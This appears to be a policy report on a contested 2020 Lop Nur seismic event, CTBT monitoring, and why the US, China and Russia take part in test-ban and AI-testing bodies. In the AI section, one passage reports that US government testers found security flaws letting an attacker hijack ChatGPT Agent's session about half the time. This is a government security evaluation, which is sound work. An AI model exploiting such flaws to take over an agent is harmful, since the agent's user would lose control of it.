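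*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper Philipp Rombach wrote for the Berlin research institute SWP in August 2026, estimates the yield at 200 to 400 tonnes. He starts from 10 tonnes, a figure he attributes to the State Department, and multiplies it by 20 to 40 on the assumption that a cavity muffled the blast. He then argues that so large a yield points to a nuclear explosion, since the conventional blasts in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the blast, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, a conventional charge of 5 or 10 tonnes, which the treaty allows, would explain the signal equally well.

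### What independent analysts found

NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look similar when the data come mainly from a single good station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

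Rombach considers the evidence inconclusive too, but he goes further than NORSAR or the secretariat by describing the signal as two distinct explosions and saying it fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. He also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. The secretariat's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart, which would rule out such a collapse if they were exact, but they probably aren't. At a distance of 720 km, a three-degree error in a signal's direction moves its apparent source by about 38 km.

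The same uncertainty affects the American claim. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but Osugi puts the secretariat's estimated positions more than 100 km from it. Yeaw also described a single explosion, which is hard to match with two events unless the second was a collapse or some other after-effect.

Kitov searched the network's data for events that the IDC's routine processing might have missed. He used 76 known events as templates and looked for weaker signals of a similar shape, in an area about the size of France, from 21 to 23 June. The automated search found 30 events, twelve of them on 22 June, but no analyst had reviewed them. Most occurred during the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to him that they came largely from mines and other industry. He did not know the alleged time when he ran the search, and he did not single out anything at 09:18. His templates seem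 to have come from ordinary events since 2003, so they may have been a poor match for a muffled nuclear test. Still, small tremors are common enough in the wider region that an ordinary cause is plausible.

Satellite images have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They caution that the site is large and that a test might leave no visible trace. China could also have dug a chamber before March. Rodgers and Bermudez found nothing at the site in public earthquake catalogues, and Lewis found no sign of a test in public seismic data. These results are weak evidence about a magnitude 2.75 event, which even the IDC's own bulletin had missed.

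The public evidence indicates that there was a small seismic event in the region and that its waves had some features of an explosion. It does not prove that the event was an explosion, and a seismometer cannot distinguish a nuclear blast from a chemical one of the same size. The United States may still be right, but if so, the proof is in evidence it has not published.

### What China's own stations could add

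China's five certified stations had resumed sending data in August 2019, after the contract dispute, so they should have been transmitting in June 2020. Neither the secretariat nor either government appears to have said publicly whether the stations were transmitting or what they recorded.

The seismic data would probably not decide the matter. China's two certified seismic stations were at Lanzhou, roughly twice as far from Lop Nur as PS23, and at Hailar, farther still. Osugi reports that NORSAR found that only the station in Kazakhstan had detected the events. Rombach writes that national monitoring stations also recorded the event, but doesn't name them.

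The radionuclide station at Lanzhou may be more important because it lies east of the test site and could have collected radioactive particles if the wind carried them that way. Member states with access to the data can check its readings for the following days. An ordinary reading would not rule out a Chinese test, since a well-contained explosion might release very little radioactive material, but a gap in the data at that time would be worth explaining.

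China also has earthquake monitoring stations outside the IMS, some almost certainly closer to Lop Nur than PS23. Publishing their recordings would be a fairly easy way for China to support its denial. Rombach argues that if Beijing does not respond openly, there will be strong grounds to conclude that it carried out a test. That gives its silence too much weight, because governments routinely refuse to discuss activity at weapons sites, whether or not they have broken a rule.

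### What ratification would change

Inspections would become possible only once all nine missing Annex 2 states had ratified the treaty. Even if the United States and China ratified, the treaty could not enter into force without the other seven.

If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, the United States could have asked China to explain the event, and China would have had 48 hours to respond. The United States could also have requested an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's Executive Council would have had to approve it, and China could not have vetoed it. Inspectors could have arrived within six days of the request to look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gases.

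Speed matters because much of this evidence disappears. Xenon-133, one of the gases inspectors would look for, loses half its radioactivity in a little over five days. By the time DiNanno spoke, more than five years after the June 2020 event, any that had leaked out was long gone. A chamber and long-lived debris might still be there, but inspectors would have to know where to drill.

Inspectors could also have searched the wrong area. The treaty's Protocol limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 km across in any direction, which is too small to include both of the secretariat's positions. The United States would have had to choose an area, probably with the help of its own intelligence. Even if inspectors had found the site, they might not have learned what the explosion was for. Rodgers and Bermudez raise the possibility of an accident, and point to an American safety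 test in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tonnes.

Osugi also suggests that, had the treaty been in force, China could have given notice of planned explosions above 300 tonnes, which might have prevented the suspicion. But a conventional blast that produced this signal without a cavity would have been only about 5 tonnes, far below that threshold.

Ratification would not make a faint signal more informative or lower the network's threshold of about 500 tonnes. The treaty would oblige China to send data from its listed stations, but none of the seismic ones is near Lop Nur. Better analysis and closer instruments could lower the threshold, and neither requires the treaty.

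Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear policy, told NPR that he took the claim seriously partly because secret intelligence might support it. That is a fair reason to keep an open mind, but other governments cannot weigh evidence they have not seen. The treaty would let a state use its own intelligence to support an inspection request without disclosing all of it. The need to win 30 votes would give the state a reason to share more, whereas at present it can make the accusation in a speech and take no further steps.

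### Talks outside the treaty

By September 2026 the United States was also raising the matter with China privately. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments had been talking quietly about China's arsenal. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), they had met alongside international gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, where American officials pressed China to respond to the allegation of low-yield tests. The Americans also proposed installing radiation detectors and seismic instruments, and giving advance notice of missile launches.

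Sensors close to a test site would address the weakness of the June 2020 evidence more directly than ratification would. They could record small events clearly enough to locate them and might detect leaking gas. China and the United States could install them without waiting for the other states whose ratification is still missing. But unless the two governments agreed to share the readings, the rest of the CTBTO's members would again have to rely on what those governments told them.

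In early October CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* described informal, preliminary discussions between the two countries about visiting each other's nuclear facilities. One of its sources said that Chinese officials had first raised the idea, and that the United States would be open to discussing visits to test sites as well as laboratories. Such visits would be a change for China, which had declined the Biden administration's invitation to visit the Nevada test site, according to Rombach. A visit arranged in advance would build some trust, but the host would choose the date and presumably much of the route, so it could not replace an inspection after a suspicious event.

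The United States is working on the detection problem by itself. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October that the country had used conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot a muffled nuclear test. Recordings from such an experiment could help analysts reinterpret old signals, although differences in rock and chamber shape would limit the comparison with Lop Nur.

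On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. China had until then resisted three-way arms control talks (Tang 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). The subject is broad enough to include sensors at test sites, but the leaders announced no such measure.

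## Why non-ratifying states take part, and what their participation is worth

The United States and China both help pay for the treaty's monitoring network, host parts of it and use its data, though neither has a general duty to keep it running. The United States cited one of the network's stations when it accused China of a nuclear test at Lop Nur. Both governments must expect something in return for their support, and how far others can rely on them depends on what that is. A motive helps predict whether a government will keep taking part only if it fits what that government has already done and would still hold under leaders who dislike the treaty.

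### What a government gets for taking part

American intelligence officials argued in 2007 that the data was valuable because the United States could not enter sensitive places such as Iran and China. Apart from seismic signals, it could monitor them only through CTBTO stations, The Washington Times reported. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper that a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada had picked up traces of radioactive material from North Korea's test of October 2006. The detection is a good argument for the network but a weaker one for stations inside closed countries, since Yellowknife is thousands of kilometres from North Korea.

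Later events have only partly supported the officials. The Commission did certify stations in China, but they sent no data for months during a contract dispute, and Iran's stopped sending data altogether. Host states can cut off the readings that Washington could not get any other way.

The United States has continued to want the data even under governments that opposed the treaty. George W. Bush's administration kept funding the monitoring, and Congress exempted it from the 2017 restriction. The price is also low, since the United States has a 22% share and other members pay about $3.50 for each dollar it pays. But the data keep arriving when the bill is unpaid, so wanting them gives a government a reason to stay in the Commission but not to pay on time.

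Membership also brings a vote and staff posts, and one American official in 2007 valued having "our eyes and ears" in the organisation. But a state gets its seat just by signing, and losing its vote did little to make the United States pay sooner. The seat therefore gives a state good reason never to withdraw its signature, but almost no incentive to do more. Because keeping the seat requires so little, most new governments would probably keep the signature in place.

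The network's civil uses appeal to officials with no interest in nuclear weapons. Tsunami centres use its readings, and at a UN meeting described by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025), New Zealand praised its scientific as well as its disarmament functions. Warning centres need data whoever is in office, so this reason for taking part should outlast most elections. However, it is strongest in countries without good instruments of their own, and the United States has its own tsunami warning centres. Civil agencies also have little use for radionuclide stations except after a nuclear accident, and several of Russia's stations stopped sending data after one in 2019.

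Concern for reputation fits much of China's conduct. Its stations made progress around visits by the head of the secretariat, and in 2025 it voted for a UN resolution supporting the treaty, which it has not ratified. A government that wants credit will tend to favour ceremonies and votes over the dull work of keeping an auxiliary station running. The strength of this motive also depends heavily on who is in power. The American government was willing to cast the only vote against the same resolution.

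Rival states also take part because the network supplies evidence they can use against an opponent or in their own defence. In February 2026 the United States quoted a reading from Kazakhstan, and China replied by quoting the secretariat's first statement. Rivalry will outlast any one government, but it also gives states a reason to withhold readings that might help the other side.

The United States also has its own detection system, which dates from the middle of the last century. Kommersant reports that Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, wants the country to have its own means of identifying foreign tests that break the treaty. The newspaper suggests that Washington could then use its own evidence, rather than the IMS's, to blame others for ending the testing moratorium. Other governments could not easily check the claim.

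### Cheap cooperation and costly cooperation

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a reason to distrust good compliance records: states may keep agreements mainly because the agreements require little of them. They were answering the "managerial" school, whose members had observed that states keep most of their agreements, blamed most lapses on unclear rules or a lack of means, and concluded that penalties matter little.

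One measure of an agreement's depth is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. States usually have more to gain by cheating on deeper agreements, so it takes a heavier penalty to deter them. A government keeps cooperating only when the penalty it expects for withholding something is at least as large as the gain. At the test-ban body in Vienna, the penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of a vote, and the penalty for withheld data is mostly embarrassment. Cooperation should therefore hold where the gain from withholding is small and fail where it is large.

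The Russian case fits this well. Air-sample readings sent on an ordinary day reveal little, but readings sent after a secret reactor accident could have revealed something about a new weapon. The managerial school's explanation fits the auxiliary stations that fail because a poor host cannot afford a new sensor. The two explanations apply to different gaps in the data. A rich host's many years of reliable transmission are weak evidence of what it will do after a suspicious explosion.

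Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), ask why states would choose weak commitments. They compare legal arrangements by how strongly the rules bind, how precise they are and how much authority states delegate to a third party. Hard law is strong in all three respects. It makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts states' freedom more. Soft law is weaker in at least one respect and suits governments that are unsure how much a rule will burden them later.

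By this measure the interim system is an unusual mixture of hard and soft law. It is very precise, with a named site for almost every station. Members delegate data processing to the secretariat but judge events themselves, and the general duty to send data is not yet binding. Because these commitments are soft, the United States and China could join without settling whether they would ever accept the ban. Abbott and Snidal regard soft law as sometimes a step towards harder law and sometimes a lasting arrangement. The interim system has been both, since 179 states have ratified the treaty but nine whose ratification it needs to enter into force have not.

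### What Russia did after revoking its ratification

On 5 October 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia could offer the United States "a tit-for-tat response" by matching the US status under the test-ban treaty. That month the two houses of Russia's parliament passed the bill revoking ratification by 415 votes to 0 and 156 to 0 (Kuramitsu 2023, *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). No state had revoked its ratification of the treaty before.

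Russia's ratification law of 2000 also set out how the country would cooperate with the monitoring system. ICAN, an international campaign against nuclear weapons, reported that the law withdrawing ratification removed only the article on ratification. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, promised in TASS's *Moratorium on nuclear tests remains* that Russia would "share its data and receive others' data". He added that the United States already had all the network's data without having ratified. Floyd, the head of the secretariat, said that Russia would also stay in the Commission "with the same obligations and rights" as other signatories.

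Valentina Matviyenko, the speaker of Russia's upper house, sounded less settled. She said the treaty was a "sham" unless the United States began to meet its obligations, and she saw no point in Russia's taking part in "this imitation any further", according to Interfax's *Russia's Federation Council approves CTBT de-ratification*. Three years later Russia was still taking part, even though the United States had not ratified the treaty.

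Russia finished its last station weeks after revoking its ratification. In November 2026, Floyd told Kommersant that Russia was running its 32 facilities and sending their data to Vienna. He had visited the newest station earlier that year. Russian experts were also in Namibia, where about 250 people from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an on-site inspection. Floyd depends on Russian goodwill, so he had good reason to be polite. His account supports the claim that Russia generally sends data, but it does not show that every station has worked without gaps.

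Observers disagreed about how far Moscow would go. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Another blow to arms control* warned that the step might lead Russia to withdraw its signature or resume testing, just as its gradual exit from a treaty on conventional forces in Europe had begun with a suspension. RSIS's *Russia’s Revocation of its Ratification of the CTBT* (2024), from a school of international studies in Singapore, described the revocation as a calibrated move in Russia's dealings with the West, unlikely to lead to escalation. So far the second forecast has been more accurate, at least for the monitoring.

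Russia defends its 2023 revocation of ratification on grounds of equality. Mikhail Kondratenkov, a Russian diplomat quoted by TASS, called it a "natural response" to the disparity with the United States. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, complained in RMF24's *Nuklearna presja Moskwy. Rosja wraca do niepokojącej retoryki* (2026) that Russia had kept its status as a ratifying state for more than 20 years while Washington made no progress towards ratifying. The grievance has a basis, because Russia had accepted a commitment that its main rival refused. But the European Council on Foreign Relations points out that American policy had not changed for 25 years, so it cannot explain why Russia acted in 2023. The war in Ukraine more likely explains the timing.

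Ratification had not kept Russia's stations on the air in 2019, and revoking it did not silence them.

### What the United States did after October 2025

The United States cast the only vote against the 2025 resolution on the treaty in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It explained its opposition in a statement dated 31 October, the day after Donald Trump's announcement on nuclear testing. The resolution received 168 votes in favour, with three abstentions, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). Russia and China both voted in favour, but their votes are weak evidence of what they intend, because the resolution called for the treaty's entry into force and both are holding that up.

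The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives two reasons for the vote: some paragraphs conflicted with American policy or were under policy review, and the country was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". It does not mention stations, data or dues, so it gives no indication of whether American cooperation will continue.

The United States also voted against the resolution in 2020, under the first Trump administration (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*), although an activist quoted by IPS called the later vote the first. The United States stayed in the Commission after the 2020 vote and was still donating equipment or expertise in 2025.

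Much less time has passed since the second vote. Neither Washington nor the secretariat appears to have announced any cut in American data or technical help, and an American official publicly cited the network's readings in February 2026. Floyd does seem to have had less high-level contact with Washington than with Moscow. In AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), he said he had met State Department officials and would welcome a meeting with the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. He had recently put his case to Russia's foreign minister in person.

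| Form of participation | Russia since November 2023 | United States since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | 2025 bill paid in full; part-payer for 2026 in August 2026 | 2025 bill paid in part; no recorded payment for 2026 by late August |
| Stations | Last of 32 facilities certified in December 2023 | No announced closures |
| Data | Still arriving in November 2026, according to Floyd | No announced change |
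| UN resolution of 2025 | In favour | Against |

The unpaid dues are the only visible change in American cooperation, and they are hard to attribute to the testing announcement. The 2025 dues had already been outstanding for most of a year when the announcement came, and Congress passed the next budget late. In a September speech, published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, but he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

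Russia and the United States both changed their declared position on the treaty without any known change to their stations. This suggests that the technical work is somewhat protected from politics, perhaps because specialists run it and national leaders rarely think about it. Neither case shows what would happen if one of the two countries set off a nuclear explosion. Its government would then have a strong reason to cut off data from its own stations, just when other countries most needed it.

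### The argument for taking what is offered

Supporters of the treaty want the Commission to keep working with states that will not ratify, while urging them to do so. One of their arguments, that the network needs these states' stations and money, is easy to confirm. The United States, Russia and China account for 82 of the 337 facilities on the station list, almost a quarter. American and Chinese dues cover about 42% of the budget. A network built only by states that had ratified would have had large gaps, including around the three countries whose tests would matter most.

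They also argue that running the system shows verification works. Floyd told Kommersant that the IMS was designed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes of TNT or more and now detects explosions half that size. The IMS also recorded all six North Korean tests. In another speech that the Arms Control Association published, in October 2026, Kimball called the system "more effective than envisioned by the treaty's negotiators".

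In 2007 Bush's political appointees objected that the treaty's verification was too weak to stop others from cheating, and that the United States might one day have to test to be sure its weapons still worked. A country that obeyed the ban could then fall behind one that secretly carried out small tests. Floyd concedes that the IMS will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, which the treaty also bans. The exercise in Namibia cannot make up for this limit, because the "inspected state" there is a team of colleagues following a script.

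The critics' argument about detection is stronger than their argument about advantage. Kimball notes that the United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests. It therefore has more test data than anyone else, and a general return to testing would help its rivals catch up. But partial participation would appeal as a permanent policy to someone who accepts the critics' view, because the United States gets the monitoring data and keeps the right to test.

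Supporters also assume, though they seldom say so, that a state shut out of the Commission would not respond by ratifying. Nobody has tested this by excluding a state. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 over objections to the ban and its verification, and the loss of foreign seismic data would have changed few votes. The Commission would also have lost its American stations if it had excluded the United States. The assumption seems right for the United States, but it may be less so for a smaller country with no other source of data.

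### Did monitoring keep the moratorium alive?

The most ambitious claim for partial participation is that it helps to prevent nuclear tests. The decline in testing seems to support this. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. That is fewer than one every two years, compared with about 40 a year before that.

It is hard to credit the monitoring network with ending Soviet, American and Chinese nuclear tests, because all three countries stopped before it existed. The Soviet Union last tested on 24 October 1990, according to Digi24, a Romanian news site. The United States stopped in 1992 and China in the summer of 1996. The treaty's signatories set up the Preparatory Commission, which built the network, that November.

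Monitoring might still have kept the big nuclear powers from resuming tests, but there are other possible explanations. They had data from hundreds of earlier tests and could do much of their research with computers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Each also had reason to fear that its test would lead others to test. Russia says it will test only if the United States does first. Bjertén and Varella argue that the treaty made testing taboo, which would be an effect of the ban rather than of monitoring. Floyd's own article for Kommersant, in August 2026, appeared under a headline that described the limits on testing as a conscious choice.

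North Korea's tests weaken the case that detection deters testing. The network detected each one, and North Korea kept testing. It may have wanted the world to notice. The count of tests also omits any explosions too small to detect. If the American charge against China is true, the moratorium is less complete than it looks.

Monitoring could plausibly support the moratorium in two ways. If a state's restraint depends on a rival's, it is easier to maintain when everyone can see that the rival has not tested, and a shared network lets smaller countries see this for themselves. Monitoring can also stop a false alarm from spreading. At the UN meeting that the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation described, a speaker credited the IMS with a "crucial role" in countering rumours that earthquakes in Iran were nuclear tests. If governments had believed those rumours, some might have used them as an excuse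 to test. However, it would take evidence from inside governments to show that monitoring ever changed a decision to test.

### What partial participation may cost

One objection is that a state has less reason to ratify once it has most of the benefits. Russia's complaint about American access to the data is similar, although Russia presents it as a matter of fairness. Access without ratification cannot explain the US Senate's vote against the treaty in 1999, because the network had hardly begun to operate. It may better explain why governments are in no hurry to ratify now. A state that ratifies before the others gains no extra rights in the Commission, and it would find it harder to get out of the ban later.

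Russia's revocation of its ratification is the best evidence for this objection, because Russia kept its seat, its vote and its access to other states' data. The Friends of the CTBT, a group of states that promote the treaty, urged Russia to reconsider, but the Commission had no benefit it could take away. Ratification had brought so few extra rights that Russia lost very little by revoking it.

Large payers might use their money to steer an organisation they have not fully joined, but they seem able to weaken its whole budget more easily than they can stop a particular activity that other members want. The United States, which gets the largest bill, has had limited success in choosing what the Commission cuts. It stopped paying for inspection work in 2001, and 25 years later the Commission was running a large inspection exercise in Namibia.

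Another objection is that an interim body can become permanent. This is hard to answer because it has largely happened to the Commission, which is in its thirtieth year. Its success reduces the pressure for anything better. The supporters' own joint statement in May 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), says that the treaty's full benefits, including short-notice inspections, must wait for entry into force.

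Some of them would fill the gap with voluntary measures. Kimball recalls that in 2005 non-governmental experts proposed confidence-building measures at test sites, and that some states called the idea premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that no nuclear explosion had taken place. These experiments use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Such measures would make small tests harder to hide, but they would also make the interim arrangement more comfortable, and a government that had never wanted to ratify could cite them as a reason not to.

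China's position is the hardest to judge from public statements. It says that it observes the moratorium and that its preparations are advancing, and it votes for the treaty at the UN. It has carried out about 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so ratifying without the United States would mean accepting a firmer limit than a rival with far more experience. That is an understandable reason to wait, but it would be more convincing if China had also finished the stations that are ready for certification. Finishing them would put it at little military disadvantage.

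Floyd suggests that the United States, Russia and China ratify together, so that none has to go first. AP quotes him as saying this would be "a powerful step forward". Joint ratification would address Moscow's complaints about parity, and probably Beijing's. The treaty would still need six more ratifications, including North Korea's.

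## What the United States and China contribute to joint AI testing, and what they withhold

The United States and China both belong to the test-ban organisation in Vienna, but no international body that tests AI systems has both as members. The United States belongs to a network of government testing institutes that does not include China. China has founded its own AI organisation, and the two governments also talk directly.

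The four channels of participation carry over to AI with some changes. The equivalent of money is staff and computing power, because testing a large model takes specialists and a lot of processor time. Hosting means giving outside evaluators access to models, laboratories or data centres. Data covers test results, incident reports and records of how developers use their computing power. The equivalent of a vote is a say over methods, such as which tests to run and how to score them.

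### The testing network and its American member

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government, the network took its new name at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator. In 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference.

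The United States took part in the first joint test. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B model in October and November 2024. They used three standard question sets, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Experts met weekly to compare choices that can affect scores, such as the randomness and maximum length of answers. They also ran the tests on two software platforms to see how well the tools worked together.

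Two more exercises followed in 2025. One checked whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders of the exercise and six other members as participants. The other exercise covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The published lists of participants for both exercises include every member of the network except the United States.

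The United States therefore seems to have reduced its participation in joint testing in 2025, though it stayed in the network. The reason isn't in the lists, and American experts may have helped informally.

This work required little from a host. Meta publishes the weights of Llama-3.1, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the three institutes could test it without access to Meta's offices or computers. The network has no published common budget or scale of dues, and each institute appears to pay for its own staff and computing.

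The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and told it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that would burden American technology.

CAISI's work with companies has gone deeper than the network's exercises. In late 2024 its predecessor and the British institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Outsiders would have struggled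 to find the flaws as quickly without the company's cooperation.

These tests also show that an American company will let a foreign government examine a model before release, though the company could have declined any of the tests.

### China's counterpart, the UN panel and the Shanghai organisation

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main role was to represent China in discussions abroad. The association therefore had a smaller testing role of its own than the American and British institutes. It is not a member of the network, and neither China nor the network has published an application or a refusal.

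China is more active in the United Nations. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI for three-year terms that began on 12 February 2026. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

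The vote is a poor measure of how far either country would cooperate in testing. Voting for the panel did not commit China to opening a laboratory to outside testers, because the panel's job is to assess existing research. The United States can still read the panel's reports, much as a state that is behind on its dues to the test-ban organization in Vienna still receives the monitoring data.

China's largest institutional contribution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it first proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that representatives of the founding members signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according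 to Arab48's *29 دولة تؤسس منظمة دولية للتعاون في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Reports do not name the United States as a founder.

The WAICO agreement's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. China would contribute staff time by running these, but that time would go to teaching people about AI, not to checking Chinese models. No public account of WAICO describes a testing programme, a budget formula or a right to inspect anything.

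UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO at its launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). For now, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, mostly take part in different international forums on AI.

### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

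During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a direct dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese account. The American text uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". It gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives "in November".

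There is no public confirmation that this exchange took place. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked for a date and referred the question to another department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN later reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. On 24 November, an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as upcoming.

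Sources also disagree about whether the November talks would be the first session or the second. UDN counts a September meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the first. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* calls the November talks inaugural. The official phrase "next exchange" fits UDN's count better.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's more general account, in which Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control. China has therefore not clearly confirmed the military commitment as Bessent described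 it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to settle which military actions count as major.

Bessent had also said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the closest the two governments have come to joint testing. But sharing methods is much easier than sharing results, because a government can explain how it tests whether models help with biological weapons without disclosing that one of its own country's models failed.

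As of late September, the incident channel had no announced start date, and the governments had not said which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other, the Greek site InfoCom reported. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

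In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and assign technical staff. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but to a state office. An incident could be over before the officials responsible for the channel knew about it.

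Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The chip dispute supports his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Computing power would be among a joint testing programme's greatest needs, and Washington is trying to keep it from China. An exemption for safety tests would be possible, but neither government has announced one.

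### Why the White House accord is not enforceable

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, reported that he called the accord "morally binding".

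A commitment is enforceable when a law, regulation or contract requires it and someone can penalize a breach. The accord is a voluntary pledge. A company that dismissed its auditor would have broken its word, but no court could use the accord to order it to hire another, and no agency could fine it for leaving. An overseer could ask questions, but would need powers from another law to demand documents or stop a release.

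Other laws may cover some of the same conduct. A company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might face a case under American consumer protection law, but for the false claim rather than for skipping an audit. The government is also a large customer and controls export licences, so a company may comply to stay on good terms with it. That pressure depends on who is in office and what they want.

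Foreign governments gain little from the accord. It gives them no access to models or audit reports, and Chinese companies are not part of it. It also has no penalties, even one as mild as losing voting rights in the test-ban organization in Vienna.

### Conduct in the four channels

The table sorts what each state, or the companies under its jurisdiction, has done.

| Channel | United States | China | Not public |
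|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing power | CAISI's predecessor supplied experts for the first joint test. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips | 5,000 training places for developing countries. Hosts WAICO | How many people, or how much computing power, either state gives to joint work |
| Access to models and sites | OpenAI and Anthropic have let American and British institutes test models before release | Some developers publish their models' weights. No known pre-release access for foreign governments | Terms of access, and any requests that companies refused |
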